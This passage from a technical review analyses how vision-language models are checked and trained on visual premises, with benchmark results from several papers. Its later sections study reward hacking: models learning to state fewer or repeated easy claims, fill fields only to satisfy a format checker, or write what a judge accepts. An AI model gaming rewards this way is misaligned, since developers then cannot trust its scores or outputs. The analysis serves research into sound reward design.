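The method was clearly better than VisualPRM only for the largest model. For the two smaller models, it did worse on two of the six benchmarks. On MathVerse-VO, for instance, it scored 29.47 percent with the 8B model, compared with 35.80 percent for VisualPRM.

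Even here the gate seems to contribute little. Wang and colleagues also tried picking the solution with the largest share of steps scored above zero, a rule the gate can't affect. This rule reached 41.0, 45.8 and 54.3 percent for the three models, at most one percentage point below the main method, so most of the improvement must come from the trained judge and the facts it receives.

When Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted a growing share of the extracted facts, macro-F1 fell steadily for every judge they tested. Their own judge scored 67.46 with the extracted facts, 62.11 without any, and 59.82 when the facts were shuffled among the wrong objects. Mismatched facts were therefore worse than none, even though the judge still had the image. Oddly, a version that dropped facts scored only 35.77, far below the version with no facts at all, so missing information can't fully explain its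 low score.

### What the extractor and the claims leave out

The method can check only the claims that the answering model states. In an audit of 1,780 steps, people found that the models had written "null" for 5.9 percent of the steps that needed the image. The rate was 10.6 percent for the 8B model and 1.2 percent for the 38B model.

This audit checked whether a step stated any visual claim, not whether it stated every visual claim it relied on. As with splitting free text, an assumption that the model never states goes unchecked.

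A second audit compared the extractor's output with 534 images. About 82 percent of the extracted facts were right, and the extractor found about 92 percent of the facts needed for a solution. It did worst on relations, such as which lines are parallel, where 74 percent of its facts were right.

A single missed fact can push the reliability of a whole correct solution close to zero, because a well-formed claim with no matching fact gets a support of zero. The extractor misses 8 percent of the facts, and if misses are independent, a correct solution with five visual claims has about a 36 percent chance of containing at least one claim whose matching fact the extractor missed.

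In the reranking test, the extractor came from a different model family than the answering models, so it was less likely to share their mistakes than a model checking its own answers would be. But Wang and colleagues trained the extractor and their judge from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If both misread the same line in a diagram, the extracted facts will confirm the judge's mistake.

### Keeping only the propositions that pass

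A simpler approach is to split a finished text into propositions and remove those that fail a verifier's check. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) does this for long image descriptions with a system called CapMAS. A language model splits the description, a vision-language model checks each proposition in a separate prompt, and the language model rewrites the description without the rejected propositions.

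Instead of relying on the verifier's one-word reply, CapMAS uses the probabilities that the model gives to the words "True" and "False". Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), who used CapMAS as a baseline in *A Glance Is All You Need*, write the score as:

h = −log(max(P(True) − P(False), ε))

The system keeps a proposition if h is below a threshold, which means the probability of "True" must exceed that of "False" by a minimum margin. With a threshold of 1, the margin is about 0.37. A proposition with probabilities of 0.90 for "True" and 0.08 for "False" passes, but one with 0.60 and 0.38 doesn't, although the model would answer "True" to both. A strict threshold can therefore partly offset a lenient verifier, but it also removes more true propositions. It doesn't catch errors that the verifier is confident in.

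Judging each proposition separately helps with long texts, because a model seems to rely more on what it has already written and less on the image as a description grows. Lee and colleagues tested several ways to find objects that LLaVA-NeXT had mentioned but that weren't in the picture. They measured each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates an invented object as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The model's confidence while writing scored 57.5 percent, and counting how often an object recurred in 40 descriptions scored 73.5 percent. Asking the same model "Is there a … in the photo?" about each object on its own scored 81.4 percent.

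A model can thus catch some of its own errors when the check removes their cause. This fits Jin and colleagues' result, since a fresh prompt helps if earlier text misled the model, but not if the model misreads the image every time.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the results. Factuality is the share of propositions that are true, and coverage is the share of questions about the image that a reader could answer from the description alone.

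| Description by | Checked by | Factuality before and after (%) | Coverage before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | itself | 59.9 → 72.2 | 47.9 → 46.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | itself | 62.1 → 77.9 | 48.5 → 45.8 |
| GPT-4V | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 77.1 → 85.3 | 53.5 → 48.4 |
| GPT-4V | InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 77.1 → 82.1 | 53.5 → 53.5 |

Even a weaker model, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, could improve GPT-4V's descriptions. But it also rejected many details that GPT-4V had described correctly, which explains the lost coverage in the third row.

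Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. CapMAS raised the precision of its descriptions, which is the same measure as factuality, from 78.84 to 84.67 percent and left coverage unchanged at 60.0 percent. Their version of CapMAS first merges five descriptions into one, so the filter may not account for all of the gain. This version also took 115 seconds per image instead of 8.7.

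The same paper introduces a way to get nearly the same result without checking any propositions. Jain and colleagues trained the model so that its internal representation of each image matched the one produced by a separate image encoder. The trained model reached 84.85 percent precision with 59.9 percent coverage and took 5.8 seconds per image. For descriptions, checking every proposition may not be worth the time if one can train the model instead, but a commercial model that users can't retrain still needs an outside check.

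Filtering is also harder to apply to answers than to descriptions. A description is still usable after a false sentence is deleted, but the rest of an answer can depend on that sentence. If the verifier rejects "the axis starts at 0 percent" in an explanation of the seed chart, deleting the sentence doesn't correct the heights that the model calculated from it. The model has to read the chart again, or the system has to withhold the answer.

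## Training on labelled premises

Filtering an answer does not change the model, so it may misread the next chart in the same way. Training on labelled premises is meant to change the model. Each fine-tuning example consists of an image, a premise and the label "true" or "false". One annotated chart supplies many examples. The seed chart's chain has eight premises and three distractors for each, which makes 32 examples, while the question about the best temperature makes only one. But the model learns less from 32 premises about one chart than from 32 about different charts, because one chart's fonts, colours and layout never change.

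The distractors are there to make the model look at the chart. The usual loss for one example is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If every label is "true", a model can bring the loss down to zero by always predicting "true". Suppose instead that a quarter of the premises are true, as in RealCQA-V2, and that the wording gives nothing away. Without the image, the best a model can do is to give "true" a probability of 0.25 every time:

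average loss = −0.25 × log 0.25 − 0.75 × log 0.75 ≈ 0.56

The model has to use the image to get its loss below 0.56 on new charts. A distractor like "the dependent axis is labeled as July" does little to encourage this, because the model can reject it from the text alone.

### Earlier experiments with simple questions

Mahendru and colleagues tried something close to this in 2017, but without distractors. They turned the premises of their training questions into 527,274 simple questions and added them to the 246,574 originals. The premise ⟨man⟩ became "Is there a man?", and ⟨man, holding, racket⟩ became "What is the man holding?" Because they used only true premises, the answer to all 387,941 of the new yes-or-no questions was "yes".

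The effect on accuracy was small. On a version of the VQA dataset that tests new combinations of familiar things, such as a green plate when the training data had green apples and plates of other colours, accuracy rose from 46.69 to 47.85 percent. On the standard version it rose from 54.23 to 54.47 percent. Both improved scores come from a run that left out added questions with rare answers. Adding all the questions lowered the standard score to 53.74 percent. The accuracy of three more advanced networks on the new combinations changed by −0.62, −0.19 and +0.44 points.

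Much of the gain was on yes-or-no questions, so the network may have learned to answer "yes" more often. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding only the questions with other answers also raised yes-or-no accuracy, from 70.49 to 71.09 percent. Adding false premises about the same pictures would have helped to show how much of the gain came from answering "yes" more often.

Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, paired harder questions with simpler sub-questions. For example, "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" has the sub-question "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" Their training set has 166,927 sub-questions for 55,799 harder questions. The sub-questions cover most of what a person needs to see in the picture to answer the harder ones. People who read the sub-questions and their answers, but didn't see the picture, got 89.3 percent of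 the harder questions right, compared with 52 percent for people who had neither the sub-questions nor the picture.

Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a leading system of 2018, in two ways. Both added the sub-questions to the training data, and the second, called SQuINT, also penalised the network for attending to different parts of the image when it answered a harder question and its sub-question. They measured consistency, which is how often the network gets a sub-question right when it has got the harder question right.

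| Training | Consistency (%) | Consistency, balanced sub-questions (%) | Accuracy on harder questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.73 | 75.67 | 69.61 |
| With sub-questions | 76.20 | 74.58 | 69.64 |
| SQuINT | 76.84 | 75.76 | 69.88 |

The improvement disappears in the middle column, where Selvaraju and colleagues balanced the sub-questions so that guessing common answers wouldn't help. The network seems to have learned the usual answers to sub-questions. Even on the unbalanced set, accuracy on the harder questions barely improved, although accuracy on the sub-questions rose from about 67 to 73 percent.

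### Penalising contradictions

A model can also learn from the logical relation between two statements. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, added a loss for pairs in which the first statement implies the second. On the seed chart, "the bar for 20 °C is the highest" implies "the bar for 20 °C is higher than the bar for 15 °C". Let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities that the model gives to the two statements. The added loss is:

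L = −(1 − π₂) × log(1 − π₁) − π₁ × log π₂

If two statements are both true and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.2, its answers contradict each other and the loss is 3.29. Raising the second to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.33, but lowering the first to 0.1 instead reduces it further, to 0.25, even though both answers are then wrong. The loss falls as the answers become more consistent, whether or not they are right, so training also needs the ordinary loss on correct answers.

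With this addition, the consistency of the LXMERT network rose from 76.24 to 78.75 percent on the sub-questions that Selvaraju and colleagues had collected. Its accuracy went from 75.10 to 75.17 percent, a change smaller than the variation between runs. Tascon-Morales and colleagues also tried flipping the second answer in every contradictory pair. Consistency rose to 87.56 percent but accuracy fell to 65.82 percent, so a high consistency score alone does not show that a model answers well.

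The method did better on questions about retinal images than on questions about photographs. For the retinal images, accuracy rose from 81.15 to 83.59 percent and consistency from 89.95 to 95.78 percent. One possible reason is that the implications for those questions were already known. For the photographs, a language model had to predict them, and its predictions were right 78.67 percent of the time.

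### Transfer to ordinary chart questions

The gains in RealCQA-V2 are much larger. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned MatCha, a chart model with 282 million parameters, on RealCQA's ordinary questions and on raw chart annotations. They then trained a second version that also received structure premises, but no data, comparison or arithmetic premises, and tested both versions on the same questions.

| Questions | Number | Without premises (%) | With premises (%) |
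|---|---|---|---|
| All | 367,139 | 32.10 | 44.62 |
| Text answer | 19,525 | 29.50 | 83.97 |
| Numerical answer | 115,391 | 13.39 | 15.68 |
| Unordered list | 44,702 | 16.03 | 28.11 |
| Yes or no | 171,132 | 56.19 | 67.95 |
| About structure | 48,306 | 42.41 | 83.89 |
| About single values | 8,220 | 50.82 | 62.44 |
| Reasoning | 310,613 | 30.89 | 38.84 |

The overall gain is 12.5 points, though it may be a little smaller. Weighting the rows by the number of questions gives 10.8 points by answer type and 12.4 by question type.

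The pattern suggests that the training mainly taught MatCha to read the layout and text of charts. In the original RealCQA, most questions with text answers ask about structure, and the answer is often a title or label that also appears in a structure premise. Questions about structure make up 13 percent of the test but account for about 44 percent of the additional correct answers.

Numerical answers improved by only 2.3 points, or about 2,600 questions. In the original RealCQA, Ahmed and colleagues classify 84 percent of the numerical questions as requiring reasoning and another 7 percent as asking for a value from the chart. The remaining 10,646 ask about structure and could alone account for the whole improvement. Strict scoring doesn't explain the small gain, since a number counts as correct if it is within 5 percent of the true value. For the seed chart, this kind of training might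 help a model find the label "20 °C" but not read the bar's height as 72 percent.

The gain on yes-or-no questions is harder to explain. It makes up about half of the additional correct answers, and most of these questions involve reasoning. But when Ahmed and colleagues tested the trained model on premises, it correctly judged 88 percent of the structure premises, 56 percent of the data premises, 27 percent of the comparison premises and 13 percent of the arithmetic premises. A comparison premise is nearly a restatement of the yes-or-no question it comes from, so if the model had learned to compare values, it should have done well on both.

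A score of 27 percent is also well below the 50 percent expected from guessing "true" or "false" at random. The model may have rejected most comparison premises because their form was unfamiliar, in which case the score is a poor measure of its ability to compare values. It is still hard to attribute the improvement on yes-or-no questions to better premise checking.

### Extracting the parts of a chart

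Ahmed and colleagues also asked the two versions of MatCha directly about parts of a chart, with questions such as "What is the type of chart?" They compared the answers with those of specialised vision models from the chart-reading competitions. The table shows some of the results. The measure differs by row, but higher is always better.

| Part of the chart | Specialised model | MatCha without premises | MatCha with premises |
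|---|---|---|---|
| Chart type | 94.63 | 80.96 | 98.72 |
| Title of the vertical axis | 75.62 | 47.82 | 77.80 |
| Lowest value on the vertical axis | 73.42 | 70.10 | 97.59 |
| Highest value on the vertical axis | 62.22 | 54.63 | 96.50 |
| Category labels | 68.83 | 58.76 | 79.74 |
| Number of data series | not tested | 56.57 | 82.61 |
| Legend names | 82.93 | 73.86 | 91.27 |

These results support the same interpretation. A structure premise such as "the independent axis is labeled as Month" contains the answer to the matching question, so the model was tested on much the same kinds of facts it had practised, including where an axis starts, but on new charts. It scored lowest on vertical axis titles, which can be full of mathematical symbols, and on category labels, since a crowded chart can have 40 or 50 of them printed at an angle.

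Better detection of chart parts helped little. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the premise-trained model features from two networks built to locate chart elements and data points, its overall score on ordinary questions rose only from 44.62 to 44.96 percent.

### Single premises or whole chains

Training examples can contain one premise or a whole chain. cse-ai-lab reports results for both with InternVL2.5-8B, a newer and much larger model than MatCha. The group used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves most of the model unchanged. The results for training on chains are on the group's project page but not in the March 2026 version of the paper.

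| Score (%) | Before training | Trained on single premises | Trained on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| True premises, single mode | 69.36 | 65.43 | 72.45 |
| False premises, single mode | 58.02 | 60.38 | 75.97 |
| Balanced accuracy, single mode | 63.7 | 62.9 | 74.2 |
| Chain accuracy, single mode | 14.56 | 4.82 | 38.21 |
| Chain accuracy, chain mode | 47.28 | 42.66 | 83.41 |

Training on single premises didn't improve the model's judgement of single premises. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, even though the training and test premises share their templates and some of the distractors are absurd. The training seems not to have worked, so this run is a poor basis for comparing the two methods. It also doesn't show that a model can learn to judge single premises and still fail to combine them.

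The mix of labels may explain part of the failure. Training on three false premises for every true one pushes a model towards answering "false", and this model became slightly more likely to reject both true and false premises. Since most premises in the test chains seem to be true, rejecting more of them means completing fewer chains. If the training chains are also mostly true, the two runs differed in their mix of labels as well as in whether the model saw the premises together.

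Training on chains clearly taught the model something, since balanced accuracy on single premises rose by more than ten points, which a bias toward answering "true" or "false" can't produce. Chain accuracy in single mode also rose far more than the small increase in accuracy on true premises would suggest.

The 83.41 percent is less certain, because a model trained on whole chains can learn which labels tend to follow one another, for instance that a chain is usually true throughout. InternVL3-9B's similar score without such training raised the same doubt, and separate accuracies for true and false premises would help settle it in both cases. The project page lists the same DCP, 72.53 percent, for both trained models in single mode, which may be a copying error.

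### What else could explain the gains

The version of MatCha trained on premises had more training data than the version trained without them, and no published comparison gives the second version an equal amount of extra training on ordinary questions. This matters because the second version seems to have had a lot of room to improve. It got only 29.50 percent of text answers right, even though RealCQA's training set has 62,318 questions about chart structure with text answers, built from the same templates as the test. A text answer must match exactly, so more training on copying titles might have raised this score considerably. Such a control would be slow but possible, since one pass through all of the training data took about two weeks.

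The second version of MatCha may not have been trained on false premises. Ahmed and colleagues report that its training data included about 52,000 structure premises, and the training set has 52,665 true ones. Including the three false premises paired with each true one would bring the total to about 210,000. The smaller number may leave out the false premises, as some of their other counts do. If it doesn't, the improvement from 32.10 to 44.62 percent did not come from learning from false premises.

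Shared templates are a smaller problem for this comparison, because both versions of MatCha had trained on the test's question templates, so that training can't easily explain the difference between them. But because of it, neither score measures how the models would handle questions in a reader's own words. InternVL2.5-8B had not trained on the premise templates before fine-tuning, so some of its improvement may come from learning their quirks. A blind baseline trained on the same premises would measure this effect.

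Current models may also benefit less. MatCha dates from 2022 and is tiny by present standards. A larger model that can already read axis titles has little to gain from more practice. Data premises would probably be more useful now than structure premises, because the models Chen and colleagues tested had trouble reading values. The published results for InternVL2.5-8B cover only premises, so they don't show whether training on premises made the model better at ordinary chart questions.

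A fairer experiment would start from one model and compare four kinds of training, with the same charts and the same number of examples:

- ordinary questions;
- true premises, rewritten as questions with text answers;
- true premises and RealCQA-V2's existing distractors;
- true premises and matched distractors.

Comparing the first two runs would show whether premises are better training material than ordinary questions, and comparing the last two would show whether the quality of the distractors matters. No experiment described here makes either comparison.

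### Choosing solutions by what the model saw

Another approach uses checks on what a model saw to decide which of its own solutions to train on. In ordinary self-training, a model writes solutions and then trains on those that reach the right answer, including any that misread the image. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) has the model write a caption first, then its reasoning and then a conclusion, so that the caption can be checked separately. The method sorts the images and questions into three groups:

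- easy, where the caption and the conclusion are both correct;
- medium, where the caption is correct but the conclusion is wrong;
- hard, where the caption is wrong.

It then trains only on reasoning based on a correct reading of the image. Across several models and subjects, the largest improvement over standard self-training was 16 percent. This comparison is better controlled than the one for MatCha because both methods learn from the model's own solutions. However, a correct caption can still leave out the detail that the answer depends on, such as where the seed chart's axis starts.

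## Premise checks as a reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for whatever the model writes, while supervised training needs the correct output for every example. Premise checks can supply that score. A developer can reward a model for judging given premises correctly, or for writing answers whose own premises pass a check.

### Comparing answers to the same question

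A common method for this kind of training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one question, and each response gets a reward. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The advantage determines how strongly:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

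GRPO gives every word of a response the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which sentence earned the reward. It also limits how far one update can change the model.

Suppose the question is how many percentage points separate the bars for 20 °C and 15 °C on the seed chart, and all four responses give a wrong number. If only the answer counts, all four rewards are 0, all four advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing. Now suppose that the reward is the share of the chart's eight premises that a response gets right:

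| Correct premises | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.500 | −1.34 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.625 | −0.45 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.750 | 0.45 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1.34 |

The model now learns to write more like the last response and less like the first, even though both answers are wrong. Premise scores can also give different rewards to four responses with right answers, which would otherwise all get a reward of 1.

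Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in reward count as much as large ones, so one misjudged premise can influence training as much as a correct answer. Suppose all four responses get four premises right, but the verifier mistakenly credits one response with a fifth. That response gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only correct answer among four would get if the reward depended on the answer alone.

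### When the signal vanishes

Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, state the problem of equal rewards as a proposition. Their work involves only text. A model decides whether a document supports a claim, and writes out the evidence, its reasoning and any error it finds. If each of G responses earns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, the expected variance of the rewards in a group is:

((G − 1) / G) × q × (1 − q)

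The paper prints the fraction upside down, but this doesn't affect the argument. The variance approaches zero as q approaches 0 or 1. For example, if a model is right 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no right answer, so the model learns nothing from them.

The remedy in a second proposition is to make the reward a weighted sum of several parts. Its variance then stays above zero as long as one part varies between responses and is uncorrelated with the rest. In the experiment, the model's F1 score started at 64.9. It stayed close to that, below 65, after training with a reward for the right label alone, and rose to 69.0 with a reward that had several parts.

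The first proposition doesn't explain that result well. About 37 percent of the model's early responses earned the reward for the right label, and at that rate all eight rewards are equal in only 2.5 percent of groups of eight. A group with six zeros and two ones gives advantages of −0.58 and 1.73, which are large enough to learn from. Yuan and colleagues report advantages no larger than 0.15 in this run. Their formula can't produce advantages that small in a group with mixed rewards, so something else may have gone wrong.

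The second proposition also holds even if the reward measures nothing useful. In SEVA, 60 percent of the reward's weight is on the evidence and the reasoning, but the program that scores them checks only whether the fields are filled in properly and long enough. An explanation of ten characters earns the same credit whether it is true or false. These scores rose above 0.99 during training, which shows that the model learned to fill in the fields as the program requires.

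### Rewarding correct judgements

*OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check whether a generated image matches its prompt. The model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains a baboon and whether the view is from above. The image's overall score is the share of questions answered "yes".

An image with K sub-questions provides K + 1 training examples. In K of them, the model answers one sub-question and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the remaining example, the model gives the overall score and receives a reward of 1 minus the distance between its score and the true score.

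For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to give a single true/false verdict on the whole text. They tested both versions on ViVerBench, which covers 16 kinds of visual check.

| Training | All of ViVerBench (%) | Chart part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 54.0 |
| Single verdict, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 55.3 |
| Sub-questions, fine-tuning only | 65.9 | 65.6 |
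| Sub-questions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 56.7 |

The sub-questions gained 1.2 points over the single verdict. On charts, reinforcement learning erased most of the gain from fine-tuning. The model improved far more at the task it was trained on. On 200 new human-labelled sub-questions, its accuracy rose from 67.0 percent to 74.5 percent with fine-tuning and 94.0 percent with reinforcement learning. Little of that improvement carried over to other kinds of check.

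The comparison doesn't isolate the reward for sub-questions, because the two versions also give different kinds of overall verdict. A test without the K single-question examples would show how much those examples contribute.

Liu and colleagues also used both versions to reward image generators, which tests partial credit more directly. An image that meets seven of eight requirements scores 0 under the single-verdict version and 7/8 under the other. Suppose a generator produces images that meet four, five, six, seven and eight requirements equally often. When two images meet different numbers of requirements, a single verdict ranks them correctly only 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives them the same score.

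Training the generator FLUX.1-dev with single verdicts raised its score on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, from 0.68 to 0.70. Training it with partial credit instead raised the score to 0.79. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 0.66 to 0.68 with single verdicts and to 0.77 with partial credit. The two verifiers may also differ in accuracy on these prompts, so partial credit may not explain the whole difference.

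### Rewarding consistency without labels

Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, reward true/false judgements without knowing which ones are right. They ask a model about marked objects in a photograph, for example whether object A is to the left of object B. Then they change the image or the question in a way that has a known effect on the answer. Mirroring the image or replacing "left" with "right" reverses the answer, while cropping around the objects leaves it unchanged. The model gets a reward of 1 if its two answers match or differ as expected, and 0 otherwise. When the change reverses the answer, the two versions work like a true premise and its distractor, but nobody has to label which is which.

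The model answers each version eight times, so the method needs a rule for pairing the answers. With random pairing, a model that guesses gets an average reward of 0.5. Uscidda and colleagues instead choose the pairing that makes the model look least consistent, which lowers the average reward for guessing to about 1/√(8π), or 0.20. This doesn't reduce a consistent model's reward, because all of its pairs pass.

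| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy on four spatial tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4 |
| Consistency, random pairing | 74.7 |
| Consistency, each answer compared with all eight | 75.8 |
| Consistency, least favourable pairing | 76.8 |
| Correct labels | 79.6 |

Consistency alone achieved most of the gain from correct labels. The choice of pairing accounts for one to two points.

A model gets the same reward whether it is right both times or wrong both times. A model that matches each bar on the seed chart with the label to its left, as in the earlier example, could earn the full reward for two wrong answers. The method probably worked because the model started out right more often than wrong.

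Training with partly wrong premise labels can give worse results than training without labels. When Uscidda and colleagues trained on all four tasks together, a consistency reward, which uses no labels, reached 83.8 percent, and a reward based on correct labels reached 86.5 percent. Randomly flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered the label-based result to 84.1 percent, and flipping 20 percent lowered it to 82.6 percent, below the consistency result. A developer who gets premise labels from another model should therefore measure the labels' error rate before training on them.

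### Rewarding answers whose premises pass

A model can learn to judge premises well and still write bad ones itself. Just, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *More Than the Final Answer*, reward a model based on the premises in its own response. The model describes the image, reasons, and then answers. GPT-4o checks the description sentence by sentence. The description passes only if every sentence is correct and it contains enough information to solve the problem without the image.

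Just and colleagues combined this check with the answer check in three ways. The table gives the total reward for a correctly formatted response, including 0.1 for the format.

| Response | Answer only | Sum | Soft gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, description passes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right answer, description fails | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, description passes | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
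| Wrong answer, description fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The hard gate gives no credit for a lucky answer, but it also gives none for a good description that leads to a wrong answer. If all the responses to a question are wrong, they all get 0.1 and the model learns nothing from them, as with a reward for the answer alone. Only the sum can provide a signal in that case.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each reward. HallusionBench, the last column, tests whether models report things that an image doesn't show.

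| Reward | Average of five benchmarks (%) | HallusionBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.57 | 43.80 |
| Answer only | 64.31 | 37.67 |
| Sum | 66.62 | 47.33 |
| Soft gate | 66.94 | 46.12 |
| Hard gate | 67.18 | 47.22 |

Rewarding only the answer made the model worse on HallusionBench. The 3B version fell even more, from 48.00 to 28.32 percent, but reached 51.82 percent with the hard gate.

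HallusionBench accounts for two thirds of the hard gate's average gain over the answer-only reward. On five other benchmarks, the gain is only 0.7 points. The three ways of combining the checks differ by about half a point on average, so including the description matters more than how it enters the reward.

The answer-only model also didn't have to write a description, so part of the difference could come from the format. In a better-controlled experiment, Just and colleagues kept the format and the hard gate but replaced GPT-4o as the checker with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were training. The average score fell from 67.18 to 65.19 percent, and the HallusionBench score fell from 47.22 to 40.22 percent. The quality of the check therefore accounts for much of the improvement.

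Faulty reasoning also became less common among the right answers, falling from 41.37 percent of them with the answer-only reward to 33.23 percent with the hard gate. GPT-4o judged this reasoning too, so the model may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o accepts.

The self-training method from the previous section, which keeps only solutions with a correct caption, applies a similar gate when it selects training examples. But when a correct caption leads to a wrong conclusion, the method has the model write new reasoning from the same caption. It therefore still uses the correct reading of the image, whereas the hard gate gives that reading no reward.

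### Matching steps to a reference

Peh, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *H-GRPO*, compare a model's steps with reference steps instead of asking a judge about them. Each step has a sub-question, a sub-answer and usually a box around the relevant part of the image. A program pairs the model's steps with the reference steps in whatever order gives the highest total similarity. The similarity of a pair averages three things: how close the sub-questions are in meaning, how close the sub-answers are, and how much the boxes overlap. The reward is:

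S = total similarity of the pairs / the larger number of steps

reward = 0.1 × format + answer × max(0, S − 0.5)

Here "answer" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with the hard gate, good steps add no reward when the final answer is wrong.

Peh and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 10,000 examples with such steps, then applied different rewards to the same fine-tuned model. This makes the comparison with the answer-only reward fairer than in Just and colleagues' study. The table shows accuracy on three tests of spatial reasoning.

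| Reward | RoboSpatial (%) | CV-Bench (%) | EmbSpatial-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 64.43 | 66.83 | 47.14 |
| Answer only | 69.38 | 68.95 | 49.04 |
| Answer and steps, boxes ignored | 72.23 | 69.22 | 49.04 |
| Answer and steps, boxes included | 70.81 | 69.33 | 51.51 |

Rewarding the steps raised the answer-only result by 0.4 to 2.5 points. Including the boxes raised accuracy on EmbSpatial-Bench, barely changed it on CV-Bench and lowered it on RoboSpatial. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be noise.

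Peh and colleagues tested whether the boxes matter to the answer by covering those parts of the images and asking the questions again. Accuracy fell by 11 to 20 points for a variant they had trained in two stages. However, the boxes often contain the objects the question is about, so covering them would lower the accuracy of any model that has to see those objects.

A program that measures similarity in meaning can also miss errors. "The bottle is higher than the scissors" and "the bottle is lower than the scissors" share a topic and almost all their words, so a false sub-answer may get nearly full credit. Matched distractors would be a good test of this kind of reward.

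### Making fewer or safer claims

Training on any of these rewards encourages a model to find easier ways to earn them. If the reward is the share of stated premises that pass, a response containing only "the chart has bars" scores 1, while a response with seven correct premises and one error scores 0.875. GRPO would then train the model to state fewer premises.

Just and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a description that is sufficient to solve the problem, but the requirement isn't always effective. In one of their printed examples, the task is to name a US state shaded on a map. The trained model's description includes a darker state in the northeast but not its position or neighbours, so nobody could name the state from it. Just and colleagues don't compare training with and without this requirement.

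The rule for S in H-GRPO penalises missing steps. Suppose the reference has four steps and each of the model's steps has a similarity of 0.8 to the matching reference step. If the model gives all four steps, S is 0.8. If it gives only one, S is 0.8/4, or 0.2, which is too low to earn more than the format credit. The rule requires a reference, and it can penalise a valid solution that needs fewer steps. The published comparisons don't isolate the rule's effect.

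*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) uses a coverage reward for claims about text documents. The model asks itself questions about a document, answers them, and then decides whether the document supports or refutes a claim. For the coverage reward, a separate judge receives the claim and the answers but not the document, and the model earns 1 if the judge can reach the right verdict. Vague answers should therefore fail, unless the judge already knows the facts. One example concerns whether George Orwell won a Nobel Prize, which a large language model may well already know.

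Another part of the reward multiplies three scores for each question: whether the document can answer it, whether it asks only one thing, and whether the model's answer is correct. If the model replies "I don't know", the reward leaves out the third score, so a model could get full marks on this part by asking a good question and declining to answer it. The rewards for coverage and for the final verdict have to discourage this.

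### Repeating easy claims

A model can also raise its score by adding claims that are certain to pass. If it gets one of two premises right and then repeats the correct one eight more times, its score rises from 50 to 90 percent.

Liu and colleagues observed something like this in their verifier. Given the text "a red apple is placed on a table", it may repeatedly generate sub-questions about whether there is an apple, or whether the apple is a fruit. They tried limiting the number of sub-questions on 200 test examples. The average error of the overall score was 0.083 with at most 10 sub-questions, 0.039 with 11 to 20 and 0.072 with 21 to 30. A moderate number gave more accurate scores, but the test used a finished verifier, so it doesn't show that a limit would stop a model from repeating itself during training.

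H-GRPO matches each reference step with at most one of the model's steps. If the model in the earlier example writes all four steps and then repeats one of them twice, the two copies add nothing to the total similarity but raise the number of steps to six. S falls from 0.8 to 0.53, which removes almost all of the reward for the steps.

Roy Dipta and colleagues use three rewards against repetition. One penalises questions that resemble earlier ones. Another is highest when the number of questions matches a reference number from GPT-5-mini, and falls to zero at twice that number. A third, the necessity reward, removes each question and its answer in turn and asks the judge for a new verdict. The question then scores:

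- 1 if the verdict was right and becomes wrong without it;
- 0.5 if the verdict is right either way;
- 0 if the verdict is wrong either way;
- −1 if the verdict was wrong and becomes right without it.

The reward for the whole response is the lowest of these scores, so that several useful questions can't make up for a harmful one.

Because the necessity reward uses the lowest question score, it also does little to discourage repeated questions. Suppose a claim has three details and only one is false. Removing a question about either true detail leaves the verdict unchanged, so that question scores 0.5 and so does the whole response. Adding a duplicate question can't lower the score further.

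The 7B version of DecomposeRL, trained with all seven rewards, reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3 percent on benchmarks like its training data and 69.8 percent on others, on par with GPT-4.1-mini. Together, the rewards can train a good verifier, but we can't tell from this result whether those for coverage, necessity and diversity each prevent the behaviour they target.

### Exploiting the judge

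A judge may reward responses for qualities other than truth. When Roy Dipta and colleagues asked a language model how relevant each question was to the claim, the model gave nearly every question a score of about 0.9, including questions that led to the wrong verdict. They replaced this rating with the necessity test, which depends on whether the verdict changes. For other qualities, they ask the judge narrow yes-or-no questions and multiply the results, so a well-formed question with a false answer earns no credit, whereas it could earn two thirds if the results were added.

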